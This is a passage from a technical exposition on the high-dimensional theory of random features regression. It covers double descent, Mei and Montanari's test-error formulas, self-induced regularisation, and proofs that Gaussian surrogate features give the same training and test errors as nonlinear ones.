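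The last column has no peak. The best penalty in this example is $\lambda=0.25\,g$, which gives an error of $0.25\,g\,m(-\lambda)$. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which doesn't require knowing the noise level, does equally well in the limit.

The example is a flawed model of a neural network in several ways, most of which Mei and Montanari list. The lowest error is always to the left of the peak, so the best model never has more parameters than samples. Because $d$ is both the number of weights and the dimension of the data, enlarging the model changes the problem. A well-chosen positive penalty always gives a lower error than no penalty, although practitioners often train networks until they fit the data exactly. Without label noise there is no peak, and the error is zero up to $g=1$ and then rises smoothly.

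Hastie and colleagues could remove some of these limitations within linear regression. If the inputs are strongly correlated and $\beta$ lies along their leading directions, the error can keep falling beyond the threshold, and at large $d/n$ the best penalty is zero. But the extra parameters help here because the inputs and $\beta$ were chosen to make them help, and a random features model does not require such a choice.

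### The theorem and its proof

Mei and Montanari's theorem assumes a fixed penalty $\lambda>0$ and inputs and weight vectors uniform on spheres, here of radius $\sqrt d$ and 1 respectively. The output weights minimise the average squared error plus $\lambda\,(p/d)\|a\|^2$. The activation and its derivative may grow at most exponentially, and $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_*$ must all be nonzero, which formally excludes odd activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. The limiting test error is $F_1^2B+(F_*^2+\tau^2)(1+V)$, where $B$ is the bias for a linear target of power 1 and $V$ is the variance that label noise of variance 1 causes in the predictions.

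The proof starts from the explicit solution for the output weights, which contains the resolvent

$$R=\Big(\frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{d}+\lambda\,\frac{pn}{d^2}\,I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The test error is quadratic in those weights, so $R$ appears in it up to twice. The problem looks the same from every direction, so one may average over the direction of the target's linear part, and the error then reduces to three traces. The one for the variance is

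$$V\approx\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\Big[R\,\big(\mu_1^2WW^\top+\mu_*^2I\big)\,R\,\frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{d}\Big].$$

The matrix in round brackets is the covariance of the features on a fresh input, which equals that of the Gaussian surrogate. Because $WW^\top$ does not share its eigenvectors with $\Phi\Phi^\top$, the eigenvalues of the feature matrix are not enough to compute this trace.

Mei and Montanari get around the difficulty with a larger matrix, which has one row for each neuron and one for each sample:

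$$A=\begin{pmatrix} s_1I+s_2WW^\top & \dfrac{\Phi+r\mu_1WX}{\sqrt d}\\[2mm] \dfrac{(\Phi+r\mu_1WX)^\top}{\sqrt d} & t_1I+t_2\dfrac{X^\top X}{d}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The five numbers $s_1,s_2,t_1,t_2,r$ are auxiliary parameters that we set to zero at the end. When they are all zero, the upper left block of $(A-zI)^{-1}$ is $z(\Phi\Phi^\top/d-z^2I)^{-1}$, which is exactly $zR$ at the imaginary point $z=i\sqrt{\lambda pn}/d$. Each derivative of $\log\det(A-zI)$ with respect to one of the five parameters gives a factor of the resolvent multiplied by the matching block. For example, differentiating once in $s_2$ and once in $t_1$ produces a trace with $WW^\top$ between two resolvents, as in $V$. All three traces are combinations of such derivatives, so we can compute them from the log-determinant.

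Its derivative in $z$ is minus the trace of $(A-zI)^{-1}$, a Stieltjes transform up to scale. To find that, they split off one neuron, as in the derivation of the Marchenko-Pastur law, and then one sample. This time the row they remove is not independent of the rest, because all neurons see the same inputs. They therefore split every input and every other weight vector into a component along the removed weight vector and a perpendicular remainder. The removed row depends only on the components along that vector, and these affect the rest of the matrix only through a correction of low rank, which one can handle explicitly. The outcome is a pair of equations for the normalised traces of the neuron block and the sample block, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. With $\zeta=\mu_1/\mu_*$ and lengths measured in units of $\mu_*$, they are

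$$\nu_1=\frac{p/d}{-z-\nu_2-\dfrac{\zeta^2\nu_2}{1-\zeta^2\nu_1\nu_2}},\qquad \nu_2=\frac{n/d}{-z-\nu_1-\dfrac{\zeta^2\nu_1}{1-\zeta^2\nu_1\nu_2}} .$$

Integrating over $z$ then gives the log-determinant in closed form. The resulting $B$ and $V$ are ratios of polynomials in the product $\nu_1\nu_2$, with a ten-term denominator. Mei and Montanari found that the same argument, with several simplifications, gives the same formula for the Gaussian surrogate.

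### The formula at zero penalty

When $\lambda$ goes to zero after the proportional limit, the polynomials collapse, and some algebra turns Mei and Montanari's expressions into something one can read. Let $q$ be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

$$\frac{\min(n,p)}{d}=q+\frac{\mu_*^2}{\mu_1^2}\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Then for fewer neurons than samples, $p<n$,

$$B=(1-q)\,\frac{n}{n-p},\qquad V=\frac{p}{n-p},$$

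and for $p>n$

$$B=(1-q)\,\frac{n}{p-n}+\frac{(1-q)^2}{1-q^2d/n},\qquad V=\frac{n}{p-n}+\frac{q^2d/n}{1-q^2d/n}.$$

The equation for $q$ counts degrees of freedom. A model with $p$ weights and $n$ samples has $\min(n,p)$ of them. It uses $q$ for each of the $d$ linear directions and the rest for the nonlinear part of the activation, which is useless for prediction. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) contains the same count for $p<n$. In that case, the random features model without a penalty behaves like kernel ridge regression with a positive penalty that gives the kernel method an effective dimension of exactly $p$.

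The formulas for $p<n$ explain why the bias has a peak. With label noise counted, the test error is

$$\big[F_1^2(1-q)+F_*^2+\tau^2\big]\,\frac{n}{n-p}.$$

With $p$ random neurons, the model cannot fit a share $1-q$ of the linear signal, even with unlimited data. At finite $n$, this share acts as additional noise, and least squares inflates it by the same factor $n/(n-p)$ as real noise. Linear regression has no such share because its model contains the target. When $p>n$, the share $q$ no longer changes with the width. Width enters only through $n/(p-n)$, so both bias and variance fall steadily as neurons are added.

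As a check, we can let the activation approach the identity and the width go to infinity. Then $\mu_*\to0$, and $q$ tends to 1 if $n>d$ and to $n/d$ if $n<d$. Substituting these values recovers the two formulas for linear regression. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) works out this limit in detail.

For the ReLU, $\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2\approx0.363$. With three samples per input dimension, $n=3d$, the formulas give:

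| $p/n$ | bias $B$ | variance $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 5/6 | 1.07 | 5.00 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 4/3 | 0.46 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.32 |

In this case, simulation and formula agreed across all widths. Mei and Montanari used a linear target without label noise and several values of $d$, with 20 repetitions each. They set $\lambda=10^{-8}$ because exact zero was numerically unstable. Because the labels had no noise, the whole peak was bias. This matters in practice because labels are often nearly free of noise, and one would expect no peak from linear regression.

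The very wide network has the lowest error here, 0.028, compared with about 0.62 for the best network with fewer neurons than samples. If the noise variance is changed to 0.25 and everything else stays the same, the two errors are 0.11 and about 0.80.

A small penalty removes most of the peak and barely raises the error elsewhere. At $p=n$, the limiting error in the noiseless example is about 150 for $\lambda=10^{-8}$ and 0.58 for $\lambda=10^{-3}$. At infinite width, the same change in the penalty raises the error only from 0.028 to 0.029. Mei and Montanari plotted the formula for $n=10d$ with the best penalty at each width, and the error fell steadily as the number of neurons grew. So the peak comes from too little regularisation, and having many parameters does not in itself increase the error.

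In Mei and Montanari's simulations with $\lambda=10^{-3}$, the training error fell steadily with width, while the scaled squared norm of the weights, $(p/d)\|\hat a\|^2$, rose up to $p=n$ and then fell towards a constant. If one takes this norm as the measure of complexity, the model becomes simpler as width grows beyond $p=n$. *The φ Curve* (2025) gives exact formulas for the norm of the weights, so that one can plot the test error against the norm instead of the parameter count.

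### What a very wide network computes

In the limit of very large width, the model turns out to be a familiar one. The network then uses the samples only through its kernel matrix. Two different inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ share the constant part of the activation and the linear part, which contribute $\mu_0^2+\mu_1^2\,x_i\cdot x_j/d$. Their curved parts are almost uncorrelated, so the remaining $\mu_*^2$ appears only on the diagonal. Apart from the constant, the kernel matrix is

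$$\frac{\mu_1^2}{d}\,X^\top X+\mu_*^2\,I ,$$

and this is the matrix of ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty $(\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2)\,d/n$. The nonlinearity has become a ridge penalty that nobody asked for. Mei and Montanari call the effect self-induced regularisation.

It also settles when an explicit penalty is worth having. The best penalty for linear ridge regression is the ratio of noise to signal times $d/n$. If the activation already supplies more than that, adding to it can only hurt. At infinite width the best explicit penalty is therefore zero whenever

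$$\frac{F_1^2}{F_*^2+\tau^2}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_*^2},$$

where the right-hand side is about 2.75 for the ReLU. (Mei and Montanari give the critical value as a longer expression that seems to depend on $n/d$, but it simplifies to this ratio.) In the example with noise variance 0.25 the signal-to-noise ratio is 4, so zero is best.

With $n=3d$, the very wide ReLU network has an excess error of 0.108. Linear regression on the inputs has an excess error of 0.125 without a penalty and 0.106 with the best penalty. A network with a linear activation also has 0.125, for every width from $d$ upwards. This follows from a formula in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024), in which the error does not depend on the features once $n$ and $p$ both exceed $d$. So the curvature of the ReLU helps only as a substitute for a penalty. On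 noiseless data it hurts, since linear regression would have no error. In this limit, a wide random features network can at best equal a well-tuned ridge regression on the raw inputs.

### Why only the linear part is learned

That conclusion does not depend on the target being linear. Suppose the target also contains a random quadratic part $h$ of power $F_*^2$. It enters the training data only through the values $h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)$. The correlation between two of these values is of order $(x_i\cdot x_j/d)^2$ minus its mean, so its size is about $1/d$. Like the quadratic correlations in the feature matrix, these correlations are too weak to matter when $n$ is proportional to $d$. The values therefore have almost exactly the covariance matrix of independent noise of variance $F_*^2$.

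Ridge regression is linear in the labels, so its expected squared error depends on their random part only through the covariance. Only a linear part has correlations strong enough to distinguish it from noise, so ridge regression responds to $h$ as it does to noise. For the same reason, the prediction on a fresh input is uncorrelated with $h(x)$, and the full $F_*^2$ remains in the error.

$h$ is a fixed function, not noise, so measuring the same input twice gives the same value. But with so few samples, no two inputs are close enough for this to show.

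Ghorbani and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the width $p$ grows more slowly than $d^{2-\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$, the error stays at or above $F_*^2$ for any number of samples. They also proved the reverse case, with unlimited width and too few samples. The width and the number of samples must therefore both grow faster than the input dimension to learn the quadratic part. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) shows that the peak at $p=n$ remains when $n$ and $p$ grow like arbitrary powers of $d$.

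### Zero penalty at finite size

All the statements above about zero penalty rely on taking the dimensions to infinity with $\lambda>0$ fixed, and only then taking $\lambda$ to zero. Computing the minimum-norm solution on a real dataset takes the limits in the opposite order. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the answer is the same, but the journal version of their paper still leaves the proof to future work.

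A tiny penalty makes little difference as long as it is far below the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\Phi\Phi^\top/n$. When $p\ne n$, the nonzero part of the limiting spectrum is bounded away from zero. But a few eigenvalues could lie closer to zero without changing the limiting histogram, like the isolated large eigenvalues of the previous section. Along those directions, the minimum-norm solution might amplify noise in a way that the formula with $\lambda>0$ would not capture.

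For linear regression with more parameters than samples, Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, extended the error prediction to zero penalty by comparing the minimum-norm solution with ridge regression at a small positive penalty. They bound three differences: between the true and predicted errors at that penalty, between the true errors with and without it, and between the predicted errors with and without it. The first bound gets worse as the penalty shrinks, so the hard part is to show that the other two differences vanish fast enough to compensate.

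For random features the nearest result is that of Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. Their formula applies at finite $n$ and $p$ and makes no assumption about how these relate to $d$. It uses the eigenvalues $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ of the infinite-width kernel, through two numbers that solve

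$$n-\frac{\lambda}{\nu_1}=p-\frac{p\,\nu_1}{\nu_2}=\sum_k\frac{\kappa_k}{\kappa_k+\nu_2}.$$

(Here $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ differ from the traces above, and $\lambda$ has a different scale.) The sum is the number of degrees of freedom in use. At zero penalty it equals $\min(n,p)$, which recovers the budget equation. In the proportional limit the formula reduces to Mei and Montanari's. The formula also implies that the error at the peak, $p=n$, grows like $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so making the penalty 100 times smaller makes the peak 10 times higher.

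For typical spectra, the theorem bounds the formula's relative error by about $n^{-1/2}+p^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. But this bound also gets worse as the penalty goes to zero. Defilippis and colleagues expect that arguments like those of Cheng and Montanari would remove the restriction on the penalty, though the proof would be longer and the rates slower. Nobody seems to have done this for random features. The proof by Defilippis and colleagues also assumes a strong concentration property of the kernel's eigenfunctions. They expect that this assumption can be relaxed to cover inputs on a sphere, but they have not yet done so.

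The numerical evidence for these formulas is stronger than the proofs. Defilippis and colleagues compared their formula with experiments on 300 FashionMNIST images of clothes and found excellent agreement across widths and penalties. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, derived a similar formula for features that come in pairs, the sine and cosine of the same random projection. On 1,000 handwritten digits, their formula matched the training error at every width they tried, whereas the infinite-width kernel gave wrong predictions. In their theory, the test error peaks when the number of random projections is half the number of samples. Each projection gives two features, so the number of trained weights at the peak again equals $n$.

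## Why nonlinear features can be replaced by Gaussian ones

When the loss gives no explicit formula for the output weights, theorists first show that the network and its Gaussian surrogate have the same limiting errors, without computing those errors. They then compute the surrogate's errors using tools for Gaussian matrices.

### Swapping one sample at a time

Hu and Lu were the first to complete the comparison for random features. Their theorem assumes:

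- Gaussian inputs with independent entries, a single-index target, and $n$, $d$ and $p$ growing in proportion;
- independent Gaussian first-layer weights of variance $1/d$;
- an odd activation whose first three derivatives are bounded;
- a loss that is convex in the prediction and has three derivatives, with mild limits on their growth;
- a penalty that is a sum over the weights of a function with curvature above some positive constant and a bounded third derivative.

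The squared loss, the logistic loss and the ridge penalty all satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The ReLU does not, because it is not odd, though Hu and Lu expect the result to hold for it too. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf)$ of support vector machines also fails, because it has a kink, but Hu and Lu sketch a way around this. Smoothing the kink over a width $\delta$ changes the training error by at most a constant times $\delta$, so one can apply the theorem to the smoothed loss and then shrink $\delta$.

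With a ridge penalty, the proof runs as follows. Let $\phi_i=\sigma(Wx_i)$ be the real features of sample $i$ and $g_i=\mu_1Wx_i+\mu_*z_i$ their surrogate ($\mu_0=0$ because the activation is odd). Define the mixed cost

$$\Phi_k=\min_a\Big\{\sum_{i\le k}\ell(y_i,a\cdot g_i)+\sum_{i>k}\ell(y_i,a\cdot\phi_i)+\frac{n\lambda}{2}\|a\|^2\Big\}.$$

Then $\Phi_0/n$ is the training error of the network and $\Phi_n/n$ is that of the surrogate, both including the penalty. Going from one to the other takes $n$ swaps, each replacing one real feature vector with a Gaussian one. Lindeberg used the same method to prove the central limit theorem in 1922. Each sample contributes order 1 to the total loss, so a crude bound on $n$ swaps allows the training error to change by order 1. Hu and Lu therefore need a much smaller bound on the average effect of a swap, and they prove one of about $1/\sqrt p$.

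To do this, they leave sample $k$ out altogether. Let $\bar a$ be the minimiser for the other $n-1$ samples. The costs before and after the swap both come from adding one sample to this smaller problem, with feature vector $r=\phi_k$ or $r=g_k$. Around $\bar a$, the smaller cost is close to a quadratic function with some matrix $H$ of second derivatives. If the weights move so that the prediction on $r$ changes from $\omega=\bar a\cdot r$ to $z$, this cost rises by at least $(z-\omega)^2/2\gamma$, where $\gamma=r^\top H^{-1}r$. Adding the sample therefore raises the total cost by about

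$$\mathcal M(\omega;\gamma)=\min_z\Big\{\ell(y_k,z)+\frac{(z-\omega)^2}{2\gamma}\Big\},$$

which is the Moreau envelope of the loss. A minimisation over $p$ weights has become one over a single number. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-z)^2$, the envelope is $(y-\omega)^2/(2+2\gamma)$.

We still have to compare the average of $\mathcal M$ for $r=\phi_k$ and for $r=g_k$. $\gamma$ is nearly the same constant in both cases. For $\omega$, we can treat the vector $\bar a$ as fixed, since it does not depend on sample $k$, and check whether $\bar a\cdot\sigma(Wx)$ is close to Gaussian. Because the label depends on $\xi\cdot x$, Hu and Lu prove that the pair $(\bar a\cdot\sigma(Wx),\ \xi\cdot x)$ is close to jointly Gaussian.

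### The central limit theorem inside the proof

All the neurons receive the same input, so the terms of $\bar a\cdot\sigma(Wx)$ are dependent and the standard central limit theorem does not apply. Hu and Lu instead use Stein's method, which relies on the fact that $U$ is a standard Gaussian variable exactly when $\mathbb E[U\psi(U)]=\mathbb E[\psi'(U)]$ for every smooth bounded function $\psi$ with bounded derivatives. If the two sides nearly agree for all such functions, $U$ is nearly Gaussian.

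Let $U$ be $\bar a\cdot\sigma(Wx)$ divided by its standard deviation. Each neuron $i$ is slightly correlated with every other neuron $j$ through $w_i\cdot w_j$. Hu and Lu drop neuron $i$ from the sum and subtract from each remaining $w_j\cdot x$ the part correlated with $w_i\cdot x$. The modified sum $U_i$ is then exactly independent of neuron $i$, whose output has mean zero because the activation is odd, so $\mathbb E[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\psi(U_i)]=0$. To first order in the small difference $U-U_i$, $\mathbb E[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,\psi(U)]$ is therefore $\mathbb E[\sigma(w_i\cdot x)(U-U_i)\,\psi'(U)]$. Summing over all neurons with their weights gives $\mathbb E[U\psi(U)]\approx\mathbb E[\psi'(U)]$, because the factors in front of $\psi'(U)$ add up to a number that barely fluctuates around 1.

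Up to logarithmic factors, the error of this approximation is proportional to the largest entry of $\bar a$, so the proof must also show that no single neuron dominates. A typical weight has size $1/\sqrt p$, and Hu and Lu show that with high probability the largest is at most a power of $\log p$ times this size.

Adding up the $n$ swaps gives, for any constant $c$, any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and $p\ge1/\varepsilon^2$,

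$$\mathbb P\big(|E_{\text{network}}-c|\ge2\varepsilon\big)\le\mathbb P\big(|E_{\text{surrogate}}-c|\ge\varepsilon\big)+\frac{\operatorname{polylog}(p)}{\varepsilon\sqrt p},$$

where $E$ is the training error and polylog stands for some fixed power of $\log p$. The same bound holds with the two models exchanged, so if one training error converges to $c$, the other does too. Like Louart's bound, this one says little about practical sizes. One of the logarithmic factors is at least the eleventh power of $\log p$, which is about 1.7 billion at $p=1{,}000$.

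### From training error to test error

Equal training errors do not imply equal test errors, because the two models end up with different weights. For the surrogate, the score on a fresh sample and $\xi\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian. The fitted weights $\hat a$ therefore affect the test error only through the variance $\rho$ of the score and its covariance $m$ with $\xi\cdot x$:

$$\rho=\hat a^\top\Sigma\,\hat a,\qquad m=\mu_1\,\hat a\cdot W\xi,\qquad \Sigma=\mu_1^2WW^\top+\mu_*^2I .$$

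If $\theta$ is the teacher's function and $\hat\theta$ turns the score into a prediction, then

$$\text{test error}\;\to\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(\theta(z_1)-\hat\theta(m z_1+\sqrt{\rho-m^2}\,z_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

with independent standard Gaussian $z_1$ and $z_2$. For linear regression this is $1-2m+\rho$. If both functions are the sign, it is four times the share of misclassified inputs, which equals $\arccos(m/\sqrt\rho)/\pi$. A correlation of 0.9 between the score and $\xi\cdot x$ thus means an error rate of 14%.

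To show that the network has the same $\rho$ and $m$ as the surrogate, Hu and Lu add small multiples of $a^\top\Sigma a$ and $\mu_1a\cdot W\xi$ to the training objective. The slopes of the minimum with respect to the two multipliers, taken at zero, are $\rho$ and $m$. The swapping argument also works for this perturbed objective, so the minimum converges to the same function of the multipliers for the network and the surrogate. Hu and Lu assume that this limiting function is differentiable at zero. Because each minimum is concave in the multipliers, the slopes at zero then converge along with the values.

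Besides the ReLU regression, they simulated a case that their conditions do cover, with a hyperbolic tangent activation, the logistic loss and labels given by the sign of $\xi\cdot x$. They again used $d=200$, $n=600$ and 100 trials, and the errors of the network and the surrogate were again very close.

### Predictions on the training points

On the training points themselves, the predictions are generally not Gaussian, even when the theorem holds. Adding sample $k$ to the fit moves its prediction from the left-out score $\omega$ to the value $z$ that attains the minimum in $\mathcal M$. For the logistic loss, this $z$ solves

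$$z=\omega+\frac{\gamma\,y}{1+e^{yz}} .$$

When $y=1$ and $\gamma=4$, left-out scores of $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$ become about $-0.5$, $0.5$, $1.6$ and $3.2$. Training pulls wrong predictions strongly towards the label and hardly moves confident correct ones, so a Gaussian distribution of $\omega$ becomes a lopsided distribution of $z$. Hu and Lu plotted histograms of such distributions for $d=600$, $p=900$ and $n=1{,}800$, which became less Gaussian as they lowered the penalty. With the squared loss, $z=(\omega+\gamma y)/(1+\gamma)$, which is Gaussian if $\omega$ and the label are jointly Gaussian.

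The training errors agree because adding a sample has nearly the same average effect on the cost for both kinds of features. This agreement cannot be derived from the fact that every fixed combination of the features is nearly Gaussian, because the fitted weights depend on the training points. Saeed and Montanari (2026), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that such an argument cannot be repaired, since the fitted predictions are not nearly Gaussian.

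### The domain of Gaussianity

Saeed and Montanari first posted their paper in 2022 and revised it in June 2026. They do not need a convex loss, and in place of random features they allow any feature vectors $\phi$ with a domain of Gaussianity. This is a symmetric convex set $\mathcal S_p$ of weight vectors such that, for every bounded function $h$ of bounded slope,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal S_p}\Big|\mathbb E\,h(a\cdot\phi)-\mathbb E\,h(a\cdot g)\Big|\to0,$$

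where $g$ is the Gaussian vector with matching mean and covariance. For random features with a smooth, centred activation, the vectors with $\|a\|\le R$ and $\max_j|a_j|\le Rp^{-\alpha}$ form such a set, for any fixed $R$ and $\alpha>0$. The theorem states that if training searches only within $\mathcal S_p$, the limiting training error is the same for $\phi$ and $g$. The loss may be non-convex, but it must not grow too fast, and projections of the features must have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.

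Two examples show what happens outside the domain. In the first, each feature vector $\phi$ has a single nonzero entry, at a random position, equal to $\sqrt p$ or $-\sqrt p$, and its covariance is the identity matrix. Every weight must be $1/\sqrt p$ or $-1/\sqrt p$, and the loss is the absolute value of the score. With $p=100$, a sample has one entry of $\pm10$ and every weight is $\pm0.1$, so every score is $\pm1$ and the training loss is exactly 1 whatever the weights. For Gaussian features with the same covariance, any fixed choice of weights gives standard Gaussian scores, whose mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Minimizing over the weights can only lower this value, so the two training losses differ by at least 0.20 in the limit. Although no weight is large, the scores are not Gaussian because the entries of $\phi$ depend so strongly on each other.

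In the second example, the entries are independent and equal to $\pm1$, the weight vector has length 1, and the loss is $|1-|t||$ for scores $t$ between $-2$ and $2$ and 1 beyond. Putting all the weight on one feature makes every score $\pm1$ and the training loss zero. With Gaussian features, any fixed weight vector has an expected loss of about 0.52. When $n$ is much larger than $p$, the training loss is close to its expectation for all weight vectors at once, so its minimum stays above a positive constant. The large sample size matters, because when $p$ is more than twice $n$, some unit vector has a score of exactly $\pm1$ on every Gaussian sample, and both training losses are zero.

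In both examples, the minimiser lies where the scores are not Gaussian, and Saeed and Montanari describe their condition as essentially necessary. But the condition is not necessary for every loss. Yaakoubi and colleagues' two-peaked features are a counterexample for the squared loss.

### Interpolation without convexity

Hu and Lu's proof relies on strong convexity, which ensures that changing one sample moves the minimiser only slightly. A non-convex cost can have two distant minima with almost equal values, so a tiny change in the data may make the minimiser jump from one to the other. The minimum value barely changes when this happens, so Saeed and Montanari control that value instead of the minimiser.

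They also change all the samples at once. For centred features, they connect the datasets by the path

$$u_i(t)=\sin(t)\,\phi_i+\cos(t)\,g_i,\qquad 0\le t\le\pi/2,$$

with $\phi_i$ and $g_i$ independent. It starts at the Gaussian data and ends at the real data, and the covariance stays the same throughout because $\sin^2t+\cos^2t=1$. In place of the minimum of the training cost $R(a)$, which may not be differentiable along the path, they follow the soft minimum

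$$-\frac1{n\beta}\log\sum_a e^{-n\beta R(a)},$$

where the sum runs over a fine grid of weight vectors. It differs from the lowest value on the grid by at most a constant over $\beta$.

The derivative along the path contains the velocity $\cos(t)\,\phi_i-\sin(t)\,g_i$ of each sample. If $\phi_i$ were Gaussian, this velocity would be independent of the position $u_i(t)$, since the two are uncorrelated. The velocity also has mean zero, so the expected derivative would be zero. It is therefore enough to justify replacing $\phi_i$ with a Gaussian vector in the formula for the derivative.

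The difficulty is a denominator $s$, the average of $e^{-\beta\ell}$ over all the weight vectors on the grid. The number of these vectors grows exponentially with $p$, but the domain of Gaussianity concerns one direction at a time and extends easily only to a fixed number of directions. Saeed and Montanari therefore approximate $1/s$ by the polynomial $1+(1-s)+\dots+(1-s)^K$. The $k$th power of an average is an average of products over $k$ independent copies, so each term involves at most $K+1$ weight vectors. The degree $K$ depends on the desired accuracy, not on $n$. Unlike Hu and Lu's theorem, their result gives no rate of convergence.

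### Checking the condition

Ordinary training does not confine the weights to a domain of Gaussianity, so a proof must show that some minimiser lies there. If $p$ exceeds $n$ by a fixed factor and the training has no penalty, many weight vectors give the same predictions. Saeed and Montanari prove that if random features admit a minimiser of bounded length, the shortest vector with the same predictions is also a minimiser and has no large entries. The training error therefore goes to zero for the real features exactly when it does for the Gaussian ones. This result covers a network with a random first layer, a trained second layer of fixed width and a fixed output layer, whose loss is not convex. For features with independent entries, Saeed and Montanari also show that a minimiser lies in the domain when the loss is strictly convex and has a ridge penalty.

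For a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, which has one minimiser, the test error is universal if the training and test errors of the Gaussian model converge. A network that fits its data in many ways has many minimisers with different test errors. In this case, by the theorem, the lowest and highest test errors among all near-perfect fits are universal, provided that they vary continuously with the training error allowed. The theorem does not determine which fit gradient descent will find.

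Saeed and Montanari also simulated a non-convex problem with 200 samples, 100 inputs and a hyperbolic tangent applied to the output. The training and test errors of the random features and their Gaussian counterparts agreed very well across widths, although the simulation did not constrain the weights. In a companion simulation with $d=p$, they measured the largest weight relative to the length of the weight vector and found that the fitted weights were as spread out as the theorem requires.

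### Solving the Gaussian model

Once the features are Gaussian, one can use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. To apply it, one treats the predictions $z_i$ as separate variables and enforces $z=Aa$ with multipliers $u$, where the rows of $A$ are the feature vectors. The training problem becomes a minimum over $a$ and $z$ and a maximum over $u$, in which the random matrix appears only in the term $u^\top Aa$. Suppose that $A$ has independent standard entries. Gordon's comparison inequality relates the problem to a simpler one with $u^\top Aa$ replaced by

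$$\|a\|\,(h\cdot u)+\|u\|\,(h'\cdot a),$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are independent Gaussian vectors. This leaves $n+p$ random numbers in place of $np$. In general the comparison bounds the minimum from one side only. If the problem is convex in the minimised variables and concave in $u$, it works from both sides, so the two problems have the same limit. *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) states both versions and uses them to derive learning curves.

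Dhifallah and Lu (2020), in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features*, applied the theorem to the surrogate and reduced training to an optimisation over four numbers. They assumed Gaussian equivalence without proof, and Hu and Lu later proved it under narrower conditions. With $d=400$ and 50 trials, their predictions matched the simulated errors of the real network. The test error peaks at $p=n$ for the squared loss, but at $p\approx0.4n$ for the logistic loss with sign features, noiseless $\pm1$ labels and $n=3d$. A classifier only has to match the signs of the labels, so it can drive the training loss to zero with fewer neurons.

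Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm for finding the minimiser. A correction term keeps its intermediate estimates close to Gaussian, so a few numbers describe each iteration. These numbers follow a recursion whose fixed point describes the trained model. The replica method gives the same equations, but without a proof. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) use such equations for logistic regression on random features.

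For any smooth convex loss with the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|a\|^2$ and $\mu_0=0$, the system has six unknowns: $m$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ from above, and three companions $\hat m$, $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\gamma$. Let $t$ be a random eigenvalue of $WW^\top$ and $s=\mu_1^2t+\mu_*^2$ the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. Then

$$\gamma=\frac pn\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{s}{\lambda+\hat\gamma s}\Big],\qquad m=\frac pd\,\hat m\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\mu_1^2t}{\lambda+\hat\gamma s}\Big],$$

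$$\rho=\frac pd\,\hat m^2\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\mu_1^2t\,s}{(\lambda+\hat\gamma s)^2}\Big]+\frac pn\,\hat\rho\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{s^2}{(\lambda+\hat\gamma s)^2}\Big].$$

For the other three, draw a Gaussian pair $(\nu,\omega)$ with variances $1$ and $\rho$ and covariance $m$. Here $\nu$ stands for $\xi\cdot x$ and determines the label $y$, and $\omega$ is the left-out score. Let $z$ be the minimiser in $\mathcal M(\omega;\gamma)$ and $f=(z-\omega)/\gamma$, the pull of the sample on its own prediction. Then

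$$\hat\gamma=-\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega}\Big],\qquad\hat\rho=\mathbb E[f^2],\qquad\hat m=\mathbb E[\nu f]+m\hat\gamma .$$

The equations correspond to fitted weights of the form

$$\hat a\approx(\lambda I+\hat\gamma\Sigma)^{-1}\Big(\hat m\,\mu_1W\xi+\sqrt{\hat\rho/n}\;\Sigma^{1/2}\eta\Big)$$

with a standard Gaussian vector $\eta$. Training on any such loss thus acts like a ridge regression in which the loss determines the strength of the signal, the noise and the shrinkage. In practice one starts from a guess and updates the six numbers in turn until they settle. With the squared loss, a linear teacher, $p<n$ and $\lambda\to0$, the system reduces to the earlier formula for the test error, and $m$ is then the share of the linear signal that the $p$ neurons can represent.

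The same numbers determine the joint distribution of the true class probability and the probability the model assigns. Clarté and colleagues used this to study calibration, meaning whether events that the model gives a 75% probability happen 75% of the time. As the penalty went to zero, the classifier was overconfident at every width. It was most overconfident near the interpolation threshold, where events given a 75% probability happened only about half the time. Tuning the penalty to minimize the error rate removed the peak in the error but not the peak in miscalibration. Rescaling the scores after training reduced the miscalibration at the 75% level to about 0.1%.

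### Tangent features, other penalties and deeper networks

If training barely moves the first-layer weights of a two-layer network, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. With $N$ hidden neurons, this approximation has $p=Nd$ neural tangent features, given by $\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x$. Saeed and Montanari proved that the training errors of models using these features are universal when $N$ is proportional to $d$, so that $n$ and $p$ grow like $d^2$. The features then lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a space of about $d^2$ dimensions, so it is more surprising that Gaussian features can replace them than that they can replace random features.

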